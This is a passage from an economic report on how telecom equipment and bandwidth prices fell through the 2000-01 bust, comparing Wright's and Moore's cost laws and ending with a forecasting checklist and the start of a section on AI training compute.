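Both prices and spending are on record for telecom networks, unlike for disk drives. Spending on fibre-optic equipment fell by almost half in one year. The capacity that manufacturers shipped also fell, which did not happen with transistors or memory chips.

### How far spending fell

US companies' investment in communications equipment rose from an annual rate of about $62 billion in early 1996 to more than $135 billion in late 2000, in constant 1996 dollars. A year later it had fallen about 31%, to less than $93 billion.

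The official price index used to calculate those constant dollars captured little of the progress in communications technology. It fell by 2.9% a year from 1995 to 2000, according to Doms (2005), in *Communications Equipment*. In *Prices for Communications Equipment*, Byrne and Corrado (2015) built an index from detailed industry data that fell by 11.3% a year. By their measure, the amount of equipment companies bought more than tripled during the boom, while the official figures show a 2.2-fold rise. The choice of index hardly affects the size of the bust, because spending in current dollars still fell by about a third.

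The collapse was deeper in long-distance fibre networks. By the end of 2000, eleven companies each had more than 10,000 route miles of fibre, much of it duplicated on the main routes, and many of them went bankrupt. Spending on fibre-optic equipment had risen from $3.4 billion in 1994 to $22.1 billion in 2000. In 2001 it fell to $11.8 billion. By Doms's index, prices also fell 25% that year, so buyers got 28% less equipment for 46% less money:

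(1 − 0.463) ÷ (1 − 0.252) = 0.72

Some equipment did worse, including multiplexers, which combine many signals into one stream of data for a fibre to carry. Multiplying Doms's shipment figures by the speed of each model shows that the total capacity of the main long-distance type fell from about 179 terabits per second for units sold in 2000 to about 90 for those sold in 2001.

### The traffic forecast behind the boom

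Telecom companies built for traffic that never came. In the late 1990s, executives, officials and analysts repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or every three or four months. Doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by 12.6 in a year:

2^(365/100) = 12.6

Over three years that is nearly 2,000-fold growth. Traffic that doubles once a year grows only eightfold.

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T Labs, showed that internet traffic could not have doubled every three months for long. In late 1994 the internet's US backbone, its long-distance core, carried about 15 terabytes a month. Doubling every three months would have brought that to about 240 exabytes a month by the end of 2000. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko divided this among a generous 500 million users and got 1,500 kilobits per second for each of them, day and night. Most users had modems with a top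 speed of 28 kilobits per second and were typically online for less than an hour a day.

The popular claim about internet traffic, which implied growth of 700–1,500% a year, had been true only briefly, in 1995 and 1996. Odlyzko estimated that traffic had roughly doubled each year since then, meaning growth of 70% to 150%. Much of his evidence was circumstantial because most internet providers kept their figures secret. The consulting firm RHK put growth higher, at about 200% a year, but this was still far below the claimed rate.

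His clearest example is the Swiss academic network SWITCH, whose incoming traffic from the United States grew by 88% a year between May 1996 and February 2001. When SWITCH tripled the capacity of this badly congested link in late 1998, traffic sped up only briefly. Over the whole period, capacity grew by 165% a year, so the share of it in use fell by about 80%:

(1.88 ÷ 2.65)^4.75 = 0.20

Unit cost therefore depends on whether we count megabits of capacity or megabits sent. If the price of capacity halves in a year and a link's use drops as much as this one's did, the cost per megabit sent falls by only about 30%.

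Odlyzko found in 2003 that traffic was still growing at close to its earlier rate, even though telecom companies had slumped. The collapse therefore reduced investment but not demand.

Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, correctly forecast that traffic would double every year, but the company still failed. It had wrongly assumed that rivals would struggle to get the special fibre, ships and permits.

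### Three prices for bandwidth

The claim that bandwidth became cheap after the crash can refer to three prices, which moved differently:

- **Transmission equipment** is what a network owner buys to send data down a fibre. Its price per bit is the closest of the three to a technological trend, although it includes the equipment maker's markup.
- **Internet transit** is a wholesale service in which a network pays a larger one to connect it to the rest of the internet, usually at a monthly price per megabit per second. This price covers cables, equipment, staff and the seller's profit.
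- **Finished networks** changed hands when their owners went bankrupt. The resale price reflects what buyers expect to earn from a network, which can be far below what it cost to build.

Global Crossing is an example of the last of these. It listed $22.4 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. In late 2003 a Singaporean company bought 61.5% of it for $250 million, which valued the whole company at about $400 million, roughly 98% less than the listed assets. The comparison is only a rough guide because those assets included more than cables, but the cost of laying a new cable did not fall by 98%.

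A cheap resale can still lower the price of transit. Suppose a megabit costs $100 a month to provide, of which $40 pays for the cable, $35 for equipment and $25 for running the network. If a new owner buys the cable for a tenth of its original cost, the total drops to $64:

$4 + $35 + $25 = $64

That is a fall of 36%, but it happens only once. The next year's fall has to come from cheaper equipment or operations. When the cable is full, the owner has to pay the normal price for another.

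### Many wavelengths on one fibre

Until 1996, network owners generally sent one beam of laser light down each fibre. *Dense wavelength-division multiplexing* uses several lasers to send light of slightly different wavelengths down the same fibre. Each wavelength, or channel, carries its own stream of data, and equipment at the other end separates the channels.

The maximum capacity of a fibre was 2.5 gigabits per second in 1996. By 2000, systems could send 40 wavelengths at 2.5 gigabits per second each, or 100 gigabits per second in total. Capacity had therefore grown 40-fold in four years, or about 2.5-fold a year. The best equipment on sale had even more capacity. Doms's price list for 1999 includes a terminal with 160 channels of 10 gigabits per second each, or 1.6 terabits per second in total.

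Capacity per fibre grew much faster than cost per bit fell, because every extra wavelength needs its own electronics. Sending 32 signals down one fibre saved 31 fibres but still required 32 cards to drive the channels. In 1998 a terminal with 32 channels of 2.5 gigabits per second cost about $1.32 million. The cards cost $37,000 each, or $1.18 million in total, which was 90% of the terminal's cost.

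Fibre-optic cable was a small part of the cost. Companies spent about $3 billion a year on it in 1999 and 2000, compared with $22 billion in 2000 on the equipment attached to it. They saved more on construction, because they could expand without digging up another route.

The new equipment hurt companies that had just dug fibre routes, and Doms suggests that it may have hastened the collapse of several long-distance networks. An owner whose traffic grew could add cards to a fibre already in use instead of digging a new route. The average terminal had room for 42 channels and used only 12.

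### Equipment prices year by year

Both price indexes in the table use the matched-model method. The changes in the last column are calculated from Byrne and Corrado's published index levels for long-distance fibre equipment. A dash marks years that Doms does not cover.

| Year | Spending on fibre equipment (Doms) | Change in price (Doms) | Change in price (Byrne and Corrado) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $4.2 billion | −5.7% | −6.1% |
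| 1996 | $5.1 billion | −5.3% | −9.6% |
| 1997 | $7.2 billion | −9.0% | −4.7% |
| 1998 | $9.1 billion | −9.3% | −4.9% |
| 1999 | $14.1 billion | −12.6% | −12.2% |
| 2000 | $22.1 billion | −17.9% | −16.0% |
| 2001 | $11.8 billion | −25.2% | −20.6% |
| 2002 | – | – | +2.5% |
| 2003 | – | – | −33.1% |
| 2004 | – | – | −16.5% |
| 2005 | – | – | −26.6% |
| 2006 | – | – | −13.7% |
| 2007 | – | – | −13.2% |
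| 2008 | – | – | −12.4% |
| 2009 | – | – | −9.8% |

The two indexes are not independent, because Byrne and Corrado base theirs on Doms's work until 2001 and then on worldwide figures from the research firm Dell'Oro. The earliest rows are also partly guesswork, because Doms had no multiplexer prices for 1994–96 and assumed that they fell 6.1% a year, as they did in the next two years.

Prices fell by 9.6% a year from 1995 to 2000, 19.7% a year from 2000 to 2005 and 12.3% a year from 2005 to 2009. The rate of decline therefore roughly doubled during the bust and its aftermath, then slowed but remained faster than in the late 1990s. Byrne and Corrado's text gives a decline of 12.2% a year for 2001–2009, but their index implies 16%.

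By 2005, equipment cost about half as much as Farmer and Lafond's method forecasts from the 1993–2000 trend, a gap of 3.5 standard deviations even after allowing for correlated shocks. The result is weaker than it looks because the assumed prices make the early years artificially smooth. The decline was also speeding up before the crash. If prices had kept falling at the 1998–2000 rate of 14% a year, the 2005 price would have been only 29% below trend, a gap equal to a little over two years of normal progress.

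The rise in 2002 is harder to explain. It may be a rebound after distressed sales or an effect of the new data source, which starts with that year's change. The technology probably did not get worse, because prices fell by a third the next year. The price of equipment for the local lines that connect homes and offices kept falling throughout, by 26% in 2001, 32% in 2002 and 27% in 2003.

Prices of routers and switches, which direct data between networks, fell by 15.9% a year from 1992 to 2000 but by only 11.6% a year from 2000 to 2009. Prices of the switches in telephone exchanges, like those of transmission equipment, fell faster after 2000. They dropped by 14.5% a year from 2000 to 2005, compared with 7.4% a year in the previous five years.

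### Used equipment and the faster models

Second-hand equipment explains part of the price drop in 2001. Doms reports that many multiplexers from bankrupt companies came onto the market, while Cisco competed harder for sales and other makers cut prices as demand fell. Comparing the two fastest models by price per gigabit per second shows the effect.

| Year | 2.5-gigabit multiplexer | 10-gigabit multiplexer |
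|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $54,800 | $40,000 |
| 1999 | $48,200 | $35,200 |
| 2000 | $38,600 | $28,100 |
| 2001 | $20,100 | $22,100 |

For three years the newer, faster model was about 27% cheaper per gigabit, as one would expect. In 2001 the older model's price fell by 48% and the newer model's by 21%, which left the older model about 9% cheaper per gigabit. When old technology sells for less per gigabit than its replacement, the price reflects unsold stock more than production costs. The memory shortage of 2025–26 had the opposite effect and made an older chip more expensive than its successor.

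If the price of the 2.5-gigabit multiplexer had also fallen by 21%, it would have cost about $75,500 instead of $50,000. So the glut may have lowered the price by a third that year. The estimate is rough because both models faced the same weak demand.

### What the drop in output says about Moore and Wright

Telecom equipment provides a better test of the two cost formulas than chips do, because its output fell. Counting from 1996, the cumulative capacity of the long-distance multiplexers in Doms's data grew by 116% in 2000 but only 27% in 2001, or from 0.77 to 0.24 in logarithms. The yearly fall in log cost should therefore have slowed to about a third of its former rate under Wright's formula, and stayed the same under Moore's.

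Prices fell faster on average over the next five years, not more slowly as Wright's formula predicts. Byrne and Corrado find that US spending on wired communications equipment stayed low after 2002, so output probably did not recover quickly enough to explain the faster decline.

This favours Moore, but shrinking markups could hide a slowdown in costs for a few years. There is no series of makers' production costs to compare with Intel's. A markup can't keep shrinking forever, though, and from 2000 to 2009 as a whole prices fell by 16.5% a year, faster than in the last two years of the boom. To turn a 10% yearly fall in cost into a 16.5% fall in price for nine years, the markup would have had to halve:

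(0.835 ÷ 0.90)^9 = 0.51

Equipment makers could have accepted something like this only if they had been earning very high margins in 2000. More likely, costs kept falling at well over 10% a year.

### What networks paid for transit

Transit prices are harder to track because providers often make customers sign confidentiality agreements. William Norton, a specialist in how networks connect to one another, has collected US prices since 1998. According to DrPeering's *What are the historical transit pricing trends?*, they fell every year, including during the crash. Network engineers have argued heatedly about his figures, partly because providers offer different services, so the exact fall in any single year is unreliable.

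Prices also depend on how much the customer commits to buy. In August 2004 Künzler, a Swiss network operator, quoted Norton's latest figures to fellow engineers in *Current street prices for US Internet Transit*, which gives these monthly prices per megabit per second.

| Commitment | United States | Hong Kong | Japan | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | $125 | $185 | $490 | $720 |
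| 10 megabits per second | $80 | $100 | $150 | $410 |
| 100 megabits per second | $45 | $80 | $110 | $325 |
| 1,000 megabits per second | $30 | $50 | $50 | $305 |

An American customer whose traffic doubled every year would have grown from 100 to 1,000 megabits in 3.3 years. The volume discounts on this price list would have cut its unit price by a third, or about 11% a year, even if no provider had changed its prices. A fair comparison of prices over time should hold the commitment constant, but a forecast of what a growing customer will pay should include the discounts.

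Künzler was complaining about a price that had not fallen as fast as transit prices. Networks can avoid transit fees by exchanging traffic directly at a shared site, but one such site in California had offered him a 100-megabit connection for $5,500 a month. That is $55 per megabit, more than the $45 American customers were paying for transit.

The research firm TeleGeography tracks prices by city and by connection size. The next table links these prices to the 2004 price, using larger connection sizes as customers moved to them.

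| Year | Place and connection | Monthly price per megabit per second | Yearly fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | United States, 1 gigabit | $30 | – |
| 2008 | London, 1 gigabit | $13 | 19% |
| 2013 | London, 10 gigabits | $1.50 | 35% |
| 2015 | London, 10 gigabits | $1.00 | 18% |
| 2026 | Main US and European cities, 400 gigabits | $0.08 | 21% |

The figures for 2008 and 2013 come from Fierce Network, and the 2015 figure comes from ISPreview's *The Falling Cost of International Internet Data Transit and its Impact* (2015). Switching from American to London prices should not distort the first rate much, because Künzler describes European prices in 2004 as about the same as American ones. With connection size held constant, London prices fell by 28–30% a year from 2008 to 2013.

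### Did the bust make bandwidth cheap?

Telecom companies that survived lost 90% or more of their peak value, according to Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, and buyers of bankrupt networks could undercut anyone who had paid full price. This supports part of the popular account, which is that investors lost their money but left behind so much fibre that bandwidth became almost free, making the later internet boom possible.

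But cheap cables can't account for the 30-fold fall in the price of transit from 2004 to 2015. In the invented example above, a free cable would have cut the total cost by only 40%. Even if cables had made up 90% of the cost, making them free would have produced only a one-time tenfold drop.

The timing also counts against the bankruptcies as the cause of falling prices. Equipment prices were already falling faster in 1999 and 2000, while spending was soaring. London transit prices fell faster between 2008 and 2013 than they appear to have fallen between 2004 and 2008, when the surplus from the crash was more recent. Better equipment and competition between providers explain a long decline more easily than a single round of bankruptcies does.

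The surplus fibre was also less valuable than its length suggests. Much of what companies laid around 2000 seems never to have carried traffic, because better fibre soon came on the market. The ducts were more useful, since companies often buried four and filled only one, and later owners could pull new fibre through the empty ones without digging. Transformer notes that ducts last for decades, unlike AI chips left over from a boom.

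The bust probably gave buyers a discount for a few years, on top of a price decline that would have happened anyway. For equipment, a reasonable estimate of the discount is the 29% gap between 2005 prices and their 1998–2000 trend. In 2009 the gap was still about 22%.

### Did the bust delay the next generation?

The rival claim is that the collapse held back optical technology by removing its customers. The next major step after 10 gigabits per second per wavelength was 40. Equipment makers were announcing 40-gigabit systems by about 2001, but large carriers did not widely deploy them until about 2006–2008. The step to 100 gigabits went faster. Carriers were running trials in 2007, and Verizon opened a commercial 100-gigabit link between Paris and Frankfurt in December 2009.

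The 40-gigabit systems took five years or more from announcement to wide use, while 100-gigabit systems took about two years from trials to a first commercial link. These intervals aren't directly comparable, but the wait for 40 gigabits was long enough to suggest a real delay.

The price data show how a bust could have slowed the move to faster equipment. New equipment normally wins customers by being cheaper per gigabit. In 2001, 2.5-gigabit multiplexers cost less per gigabit than 10-gigabit ones, so carriers had little reason to buy 10- or 40-gigabit models. Among the cards that drive each wavelength, the faster model was still cheaper per gigabit, but its advantage shrank from 19% to 11% in a year. Sales of 10-gigabit multiplexers fell from 11,300 to 5,800.

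Carriers also had plenty of room on the equipment they already owned. With 12 of 42 channels in use, the average terminal could carry 3.5 times as much before it was full. If traffic doubled every year, that would take

log₂(42 ÷ 12) = 1.8 years

Spare channels therefore explain a wait of about two years, and unused fibres could have lengthened it on routes where several companies had built side by side.

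Physical limits may also explain the delay in 40-gigabit systems. Light pulses spread out as they travel, and at four times the data rate a signal tolerates only about a sixteenth as much spreading. Links that worked at 10 gigabits per second could therefore fail at 40 without costly correction. The eventual solution used very fast chips to clean up the signal at the receiving end, but these were not available in 2001. Even with strong demand, 40-gigabit systems might have stayed too expensive for several years.

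Weak demand probably delayed 40-gigabit systems by a few years, and technical problems accounted for the rest of the delay. The delay had little visible effect on the decline in unit costs. Equipment prices fell by 27% in 2005 and by 12–14% in each of the next three years. If the delay had seriously affected unit costs, prices should have stopped falling by the middle of the decade, when carriers would otherwise have been buying 40-gigabit systems. Carriers could keep lowering their costs by buying cheaper versions of existing equipment.

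The two claims are therefore compatible. Surplus equipment made capacity cheap for a while and also made the next generation of equipment harder to sell. A forecaster would conclude that progress stalled during these years if they looked only at the launch dates of new products, but that it accelerated if they looked only at prices.

### The 2008–09 downturn and the pace in 2026

The financial crisis affected telecom networks only mildly, because spending on wired equipment had never returned to its peak and there was no recent boom to unwind. The price of long-distance fibre equipment fell by 12.4% in 2008 and 9.8% in 2009, slightly less than in the two years before. There was no lasting slowdown in price declines for communications equipment as a whole. *Recent Trends in Communications Equipment Prices* (Byrne and Corrado, 2015) finds that prices fell by 9.4% a year in 2005–2010 and 13.4%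 a year in 2010–2014.

IP transit is still getting cheaper, though more slowly in the largest markets. *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that prices for 100-gigabit connections fell by an average of 17% a year between the second quarters of 2023 and 2026. Prices fell by 11–13% a year in London, New York and Singapore, and by 35% a year in Mumbai, where new undersea cables and competitors are still arriving. A 400-gigabit connection costs about 3.5 times as much as a 100-gigabit one, so customers who need the larger size pay about 12% less per megabit.

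London prices fell 28–30% a year in 2008–2013, before any move to larger connections, so the decline there has slowed by more than half. The lowest price offered worldwide for 100-gigabit connections stayed at 3 cents per megabit in the latest year. A projection for a major hub should therefore start from a decline of about 12% a year, because the rates from the decade after the crash would put the 2031 price of bandwidth at roughly a third of what the current trend implies.

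## Deciding whether a trend should be expected to persist

Disk prices fell more slowly after 2010 because of a physical problem, while network equipment kept getting cheaper after many of its buyers had gone bankrupt. To apply that record to a future bust, a forecaster needs to know what let costs keep falling when spending dropped, and whether those conditions would hold again.

### Research budgets in a downturn

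Chipmakers cut research much less than capital spending. Intel's figures show this in both downturns.

| Year | Revenue | Research and development | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $33.7 billion | $3.9 billion | – |
| 2001 | $26.5 billion | $3.8 billion | $7.5 billion (plan) |
| 2002 | $26.8 billion | $4.0 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 2003 | $30.1 billion | $4.4 billion | $3.7 billion |
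| 2008 | – | $5.7 billion | $5.2 billion |
| 2009 | – | $5.7 billion | $4.5 billion |

Intel's revenue and research figures come from its *Financial summary* for 2000 and 2001 and its *Amendment No.1 to Form 10-K* for 2002 and 2003. Its capital figures for 2002 and 2003 come from its *2002 Annual Report* and *2003 Annual Report*, and all figures for 2008 and 2009 come from its *2010 Annual Report*. *Barrett* (Musich, 2001) reports the plan for 2001 that Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, described at a conference that October.

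Intel's revenue fell 21% in 2001, but its research spending fell less than 3%. Over the next two years, it raised research spending by 15% while its capital spending dropped to about half of the 2001 plan. Intel cut research spending more sharply in the first nine months of 2009, to 8% below a year earlier, while revenue fell 16%, but it made up the difference by December.

Other chipmakers behaved similarly. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, increased its research spending every year from 1998 to 2012 except for a small dip in 2009, according to Design & Reuse. IC Insights' *Semiconductor R&D To Nudge Higher Through 2024* (2020) shows the same pattern in the 2019 memory downturn. Chip sales fell 12% that year, but research rose from 13.0% to 14.6% of sales, so research spending itself hardly changed:

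0.88 × (14.6 ÷ 13.0) = 0.99

The same pattern appears in other industries. strategy+business reported that research spending at 522 large companies in many industries fell 7.4% in early 2009, while sales fell 18.5%. Instrument Business Outlook's *Corporate R&D Spending Shrinks in 2009* cites two full-year surveys in which research spending fell less than either revenue or capital spending. A company can postpone a factory and build it later, but it may not be able to reassemble a research team it has dismissed. Barrett's own explanation was that a competitive, cyclical industry requires continued research.

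Steady research at chipmakers doesn't protect the whole supply chain, though. IC Insights leaves out the companies that develop chipmaking machines, whose sales depend directly on chipmakers' capital budgets. The market for that equipment shrank by 37% in 2001, according to Vision Systems Design, and by even more in 2009. If a machine supplier stops developing its next model, chipmakers' research spending won't replace that work.

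Keeping research budgets flat may not be enough to sustain the trend either. Semiconductor Digest reports that chip companies spent 7–8% of sales on research in the late 1970s and a record 17.5% in 2008. American chipmakers raised their research spending by about 7.2% a year from 2000 to 2020, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, yet processor costs were falling more slowly by the end of that period. If progress needs research spending to grow at that rate, a budget held flat for two years ends up 13% below what is needed. Micron even raised its research spending during the 2001 bust, but its costs fell more slowly afterwards. Protecting research budgets makes a trend more likely to persist, but it can't overcome a technical problem that is getting harder.

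### Products already in development

Companies also choose which capital spending to cut, and they can protect the investments that most reduce unit costs. For 2003, Intel planned to hold research spending flat and reduce capital spending again, but it planned to spend most of its equipment budget on 300-millimetre wafers, which lowered its manufacturing costs (InternetNews' *Intel Ends 2002 on Strong Momentum*).

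How long a company can do this depends on what it was buying before the bust. Suppose it spends $6 billion a year on extra capacity and $4 billion on moving to the next generation. If it halves its budget, it can still spend the full $4 billion on the next generation and have $1 billion left for capacity. If it had been spending $3 billion on capacity and $7 billion on the next generation, the same cut would take at least $2 billion from the next generation. Silicon Semiconductor notes that equipment spending closely matched additions to capacity before 2009, but that much more of it has since gone into upgrading existing plants. A cut of the same size could therefore slow the fall in unit costs more now than it did in 2001, unless companies spent mostly on extra capacity during the preceding boom.

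Past slumps also ended before the products already in development ran out. EMSNow's *Semiconductor Industry Capex Forecast to Slump in 2019 and 2020* reports that five of the six large falls in chipmakers' capital spending since 1983 lasted two years. After every such fall up to 2010, spending rose by at least 45% within a couple of years. A two-year slump mostly affects products that are still far off, because a new generation of chips arrives every two years and a factory takes four to five years to build.

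Longer averages are less reassuring. SemiWiki's five-year average of chipmakers' capital spending as a share of sales peaked at 28% in 1985 and then fell for nine years. It peaked again at 29% in 2000 and fell for twelve years, to 18% in 2012. Processor prices followed a similar pattern, falling relatively slowly from 1985 to 1994, very fast from 1994 to 2001, and more slowly again after that.

This pattern is the hardest to reconcile with the view that costs don't depend on spending. It could mean that a bad bust makes companies cautious for a decade, which slows progress. But there are only two cycles, and causation could run the other way, since companies have more reason to invest when technology is advancing quickly. Intel's production cost per transistor also fell at a steady rate from 1995 to 2005, through the second peak. The pattern justifies some doubt that costs would keep falling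 as quickly in a long slump, but it is little evidence about short ones.

### Prices near running cost

As with memory chips, a glut can push prices towards running cost. Take a maker with a full cost of $1.00 per unit, of which $0.40 is running cost, and a normal price of $1.67. The price could fall to $0.40, or by 76%. If costs normally fall 30% a year, that is as much as four years of progress:

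ln(1.67 ÷ 0.40) ÷ 0.357 = 4.0

This discount happens only once, like the cheap resale of a bankrupt network, and the price has to return to full cost before anyone builds a new factory. A projection should put the discount in a separate term that shrinks to zero as the surplus clears, because adding it to the yearly rate of decline would extend a temporary discount indefinitely.

### A one-year slump under both laws

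Cumulative production provides a different kind of protection, because it never shrinks. Suppose output has grown 40% a year for a long time and each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by 20%. In Wright's formula, the exponent w is then

w = −log₂(0.80) = 0.322

If the industry made 100 units last year, it has made 350 in total, because 100 + 71 + 51 + … adds up to 350. Another normal year would add 140 units and raise the total by 40%. If output drops by 30% instead, the industry makes 70 units and the total rises by 20%. The cost of a unit changes as follows:

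normal year: 1.40^(−0.322) = 0.897, a fall of about 10%

slump year: 1.20^(−0.322) = 0.943, a fall of about 6%

Under a Moore-type trend, cost falls by 10% in either case. The initially small gap keeps widening if output then resumes its 40% growth from the lower base.

| Year | Output | Cumulative output | Fall in cost, Wright | Cost, Wright | Cost, Moore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 350 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
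| 1 (slump) | 70 | 420 | 6% | 94 | 90 |
| 2 | 98 | 518 | 7% | 88 | 81 |
| 3 | 137 | 655 | 7% | 82 | 72 |
| 4 | 192 | 847 | 8% | 75 | 65 |
| 5 | 269 | 1,116 | 8% | 69 | 58 |

By year 5, cost is 18% above the Moore path, although the slump lasted only one year. Output stays at half of what it would have been, so cumulative output also ends up close to half. Losing that one doubling of cumulative output eventually leaves cost 25% above the Moore path. If output had instead jumped back to its old path in year 2, cost would have been only about 3% above the Moore path that year, and the gap would have closed.

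The effect is larger for products that improve faster. With the growth rate and exponent that Lafond and colleagues estimate for transistors, the same 30% drop in output would reduce the yearly fall in cost from 39% to 20%. If output never caught up, cost would end up 2.2 times as high as on its old path.

However, a 30% drop is a severe assumption for chips. Transistor output grew even in 2001, and factories stay open when their owners stop investing. According to FRED, the services the American chip industry got from its capital grew by 2.2% in 2009 and shrank by only 1.8% in 2010. Long-distance optical equipment is the only product in the record whose output fell further, and its price began to fall faster.

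### Why the statistics can't choose between the laws

In a 2017 study, Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws on 51 products. They fitted both laws to six years of each product's costs, forecast up to 20 years ahead, and checked the forecasts against recorded costs. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they gave it the actual figures for later production. The two laws also tended to fail together, and when one forecast was far too high, the other usually was too.

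The reason is that cumulative output smooths out yearly swings, an effect for which Lafond and colleagues derive an approximate rule:

volatility of cumulative growth ≈ volatility of output growth × √tanh(g ÷ 2)

The variable g is the average yearly increase in the logarithm of output, and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. If output grows 40% a year, g is 0.336 and the square root is 0.41, so about three fifths of the volatility disappears.

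Their estimates for computing products don't settle the matter either. The table gives the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost that each formula leaves unexplained, so a lower figure means a better fit.

| Product | Moore | Wright |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.240 | 0.226 |
| DRAM | 0.383 | 0.380 |
| Hard disk drives | 0.314 | 0.364 |

Wright's law fits transistors slightly better, Moore's law fits disks better, and the two fit DRAM equally well. In the worked example, the two laws differ by 0.05 in log cost in the slump year, which would be too small to detect in data this noisy. Even the hypothetical 30% drop in transistor output would create a first-year gap of only 0.27, a little more than one standard deviation.

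Lafond and colleagues also warn that a correlation between experience and cost doesn't establish that experience lowers costs. Cheaper products sell more, so falling costs could be driving production up. This matters for forecasting because if time and research lower costs, and lower costs then raise output, a slump in output would not disrupt the trend.

### What the wartime experiment adds

War production mostly avoids this problem because military need determined demand. An American procurement board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". In their study of war production, Lafond and colleagues used three datasets to estimate how much of the fall in cost came from experience and how much from time.

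| Data | Series | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per ship, aircraft or vehicle | 152 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of munitions | 523 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by army branch | 7 | 7% | 54% |

The labour data provide the firmest evidence that experience matters. Contract prices provide the weakest, since the effect of experience disappears when each branch has its own time trend. Once the researchers allowed for experience and time, the current month's output had almost no effect on cost. A drop in output therefore doesn't by itself make each unit much more expensive, which is a reason to expect the trend to persist.

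If experience and time contribute equally, cost in the worked example falls by about 8% in the slump year, between Wright's 6% and Moore's 10%. This is a sensible middle case but only a rough guide for chips, because wartime factories mostly built fixed designs in large numbers, whereas chipmakers replace their designs and processes every few years. An earlier study of DRAM, cited by Lafond and colleagues, found that experience carried over from one generation to the next in only two of seven cases. If old experience is of little use for new chips, a year of lost production should matter less than Wright's formula implies.

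The wartime data also don't include research spending. Some of the cost declines attributed to experience may come from research that companies do because they expect to produce more. Another study, of the chemical industry, found that experience and cost were most closely linked in products that had their own research projects. If experience lowers costs through research, the effect of a slump on costs depends on whether companies cut research, which chipmakers have mostly avoided doing.

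### What can break a trend

Technical limits have the clearest record of slowing costs, and they can be hard to see coming. Pueyo (2019), in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, writing about energy use, combines both laws in one formula and adds a floor, c_f, below which cost cannot fall:

c = c_f + aZ^(−w)e^(−ht)

Z is cumulative production, and h is the yearly improvement that comes with time alone. While cost is far above the floor, this formula is indistinguishable from one without a floor. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $5 is a floor and the other $95 falls by 30% a year. Total cost falls by 28.5% in the first year, 23% in the sixth and 13% in the tenth. If a bust happened in the seventh year, many people would blame it for a slowdown that the floor would have caused anyway.

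Coal power has two such limits, as McNerney and colleagues show. American plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity in the 1880s and about a third by 1960, but average efficiency then stayed flat for half a century. Designs of the time had a theoretical limit of around 46%, and engineers had already removed most of the avoidable losses. The price of coal had no downward trend, so it set a floor under the cost of electricity. The same can happen to a computer if one necessary part, such as high-bandwidth memory, stops getting cheaper. As the other parts fall in price, that part becomes a larger share of the computer's total cost, and the total falls more slowly.

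The cost of factories can also outgrow what a weakened company can afford. Imagine a chipmaker with $40 billion in annual sales that invests 30% of them. It can pay for a $20 billion factory in 20 months. If its sales fall by a third and it cuts investment to 20% of sales, the same factory takes

$20 billion ÷ ($26.7 billion × 0.20) = 3.75 years

Lenders, governments or customers might cover the difference, but all of them may be more cautious in a bust. The abandoned move to 450-millimetre wafers comes closest to a real example, though the role of money in it is uncertain. The danger grows with each generation if factory costs rise faster than the company's sales.

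Bankruptcies and mergers affect price and technology differently. If the survivors double their markup over ten years while costs fall 30% a year, prices fall by 25% a year:

0.70 × 2^(1/10) = 0.75

That effect ends when the markup stops rising, but lost research could do longer-lasting damage. IC Insights says that mergers contributed to slower growth in chip research in the second half of the 2010s, although that growth had been slowing since the 1980s. But knowledge doesn't always vanish with a company. In the DRAM study that found little carry-over between generations, experience spread strongly between companies, even across borders. American chipmakers lost nineteen percentage points of world market share in the 1980s, partly because of the 1985–86 recession, but their Japanese rivals kept developing chips.

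A slump could also last longer than the development pipeline. In the worked example, suppose output falls to 70 units a year and stays there. Cumulative output then takes five years to double, from 350 to 700, so cost falls by only 20% under Wright's law, compared with 42% under Moore's law. By the fifth year, Wright's law has cost falling at just over 3% a year. Moore's law might not hold, because by then the industry would lack the factories that companies never started and the products they stopped developing. Telecom is the only long slump in the record. Equipment costs kept falling through it, but the next generation of equipment arrived late, so the telecom slump is weaker evidence for persistence than the price series alone suggests.

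### A checklist for forecasters

These questions are best answered for the specific product, since processors, memory and disks have had different problems at the same time.

1. How long will spending stay low? Two years is the usual length for chipmakers, and costs have generally kept falling through slumps of that length. Beyond four or five years, a forecaster should assume that missing factories and products will slow the trend.
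2. How far along are the next generations? A process already in trial production is much safer than one on a planning document. It also helps if suppliers have finished developing the machines, and if most capital spending before the bust went on extra capacity that companies can postpone.
3. Who pays for the research? A profitable company with cash can carry a project through a slump, while a supplier that depends on a few customers' capital budgets may have to stop. Public money can help. In December 2001, during the slump, Congress approved a federal research budget 13.5% larger than the year before, according to the National Academies. But that budget covered every field, so it was no guarantee for any particular technology.
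4. How many companies can make the next generation? Counting everyone who sells the current product gives too high a number. With three or more capable makers, one can fail and leave some competition. With only one, its finances decide whether the next generation arrives on time.
5. How close is the technology to its limits? The best sign is a technical measure that has already slowed, such as the time between generations, bits per chip or recording density. A forecaster should start from the recent rate in that case, even if spending never falls.

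The last question deserves the most weight, because technical problems explain the lasting slowdowns in the record better than busts do. If the technology still has room to improve and the slump looks short, the rate from just before the bust is a reasonable central forecast. If the slump looks long, few improvements are in development, or the next step depends on a single weak company, the even split from the wartime study is a better starting point, with Wright's formula as the pessimistic case. In the worked example, these three methods give first-year falls of 10%, 8% and 6%, respectively. The choice matters more in later years, so the forecaster should calculate each path to the end of the projection.

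## Separating AI training compute into spending and price-performance

On current figures, about a quarter of the growth in AI training compute depends on chips improving. AI developers got most of the rest by spending more money.

### The split in logarithms

The identity from the start of the report also applies to a single training run:

training compute = cost of the run × computing per dollar

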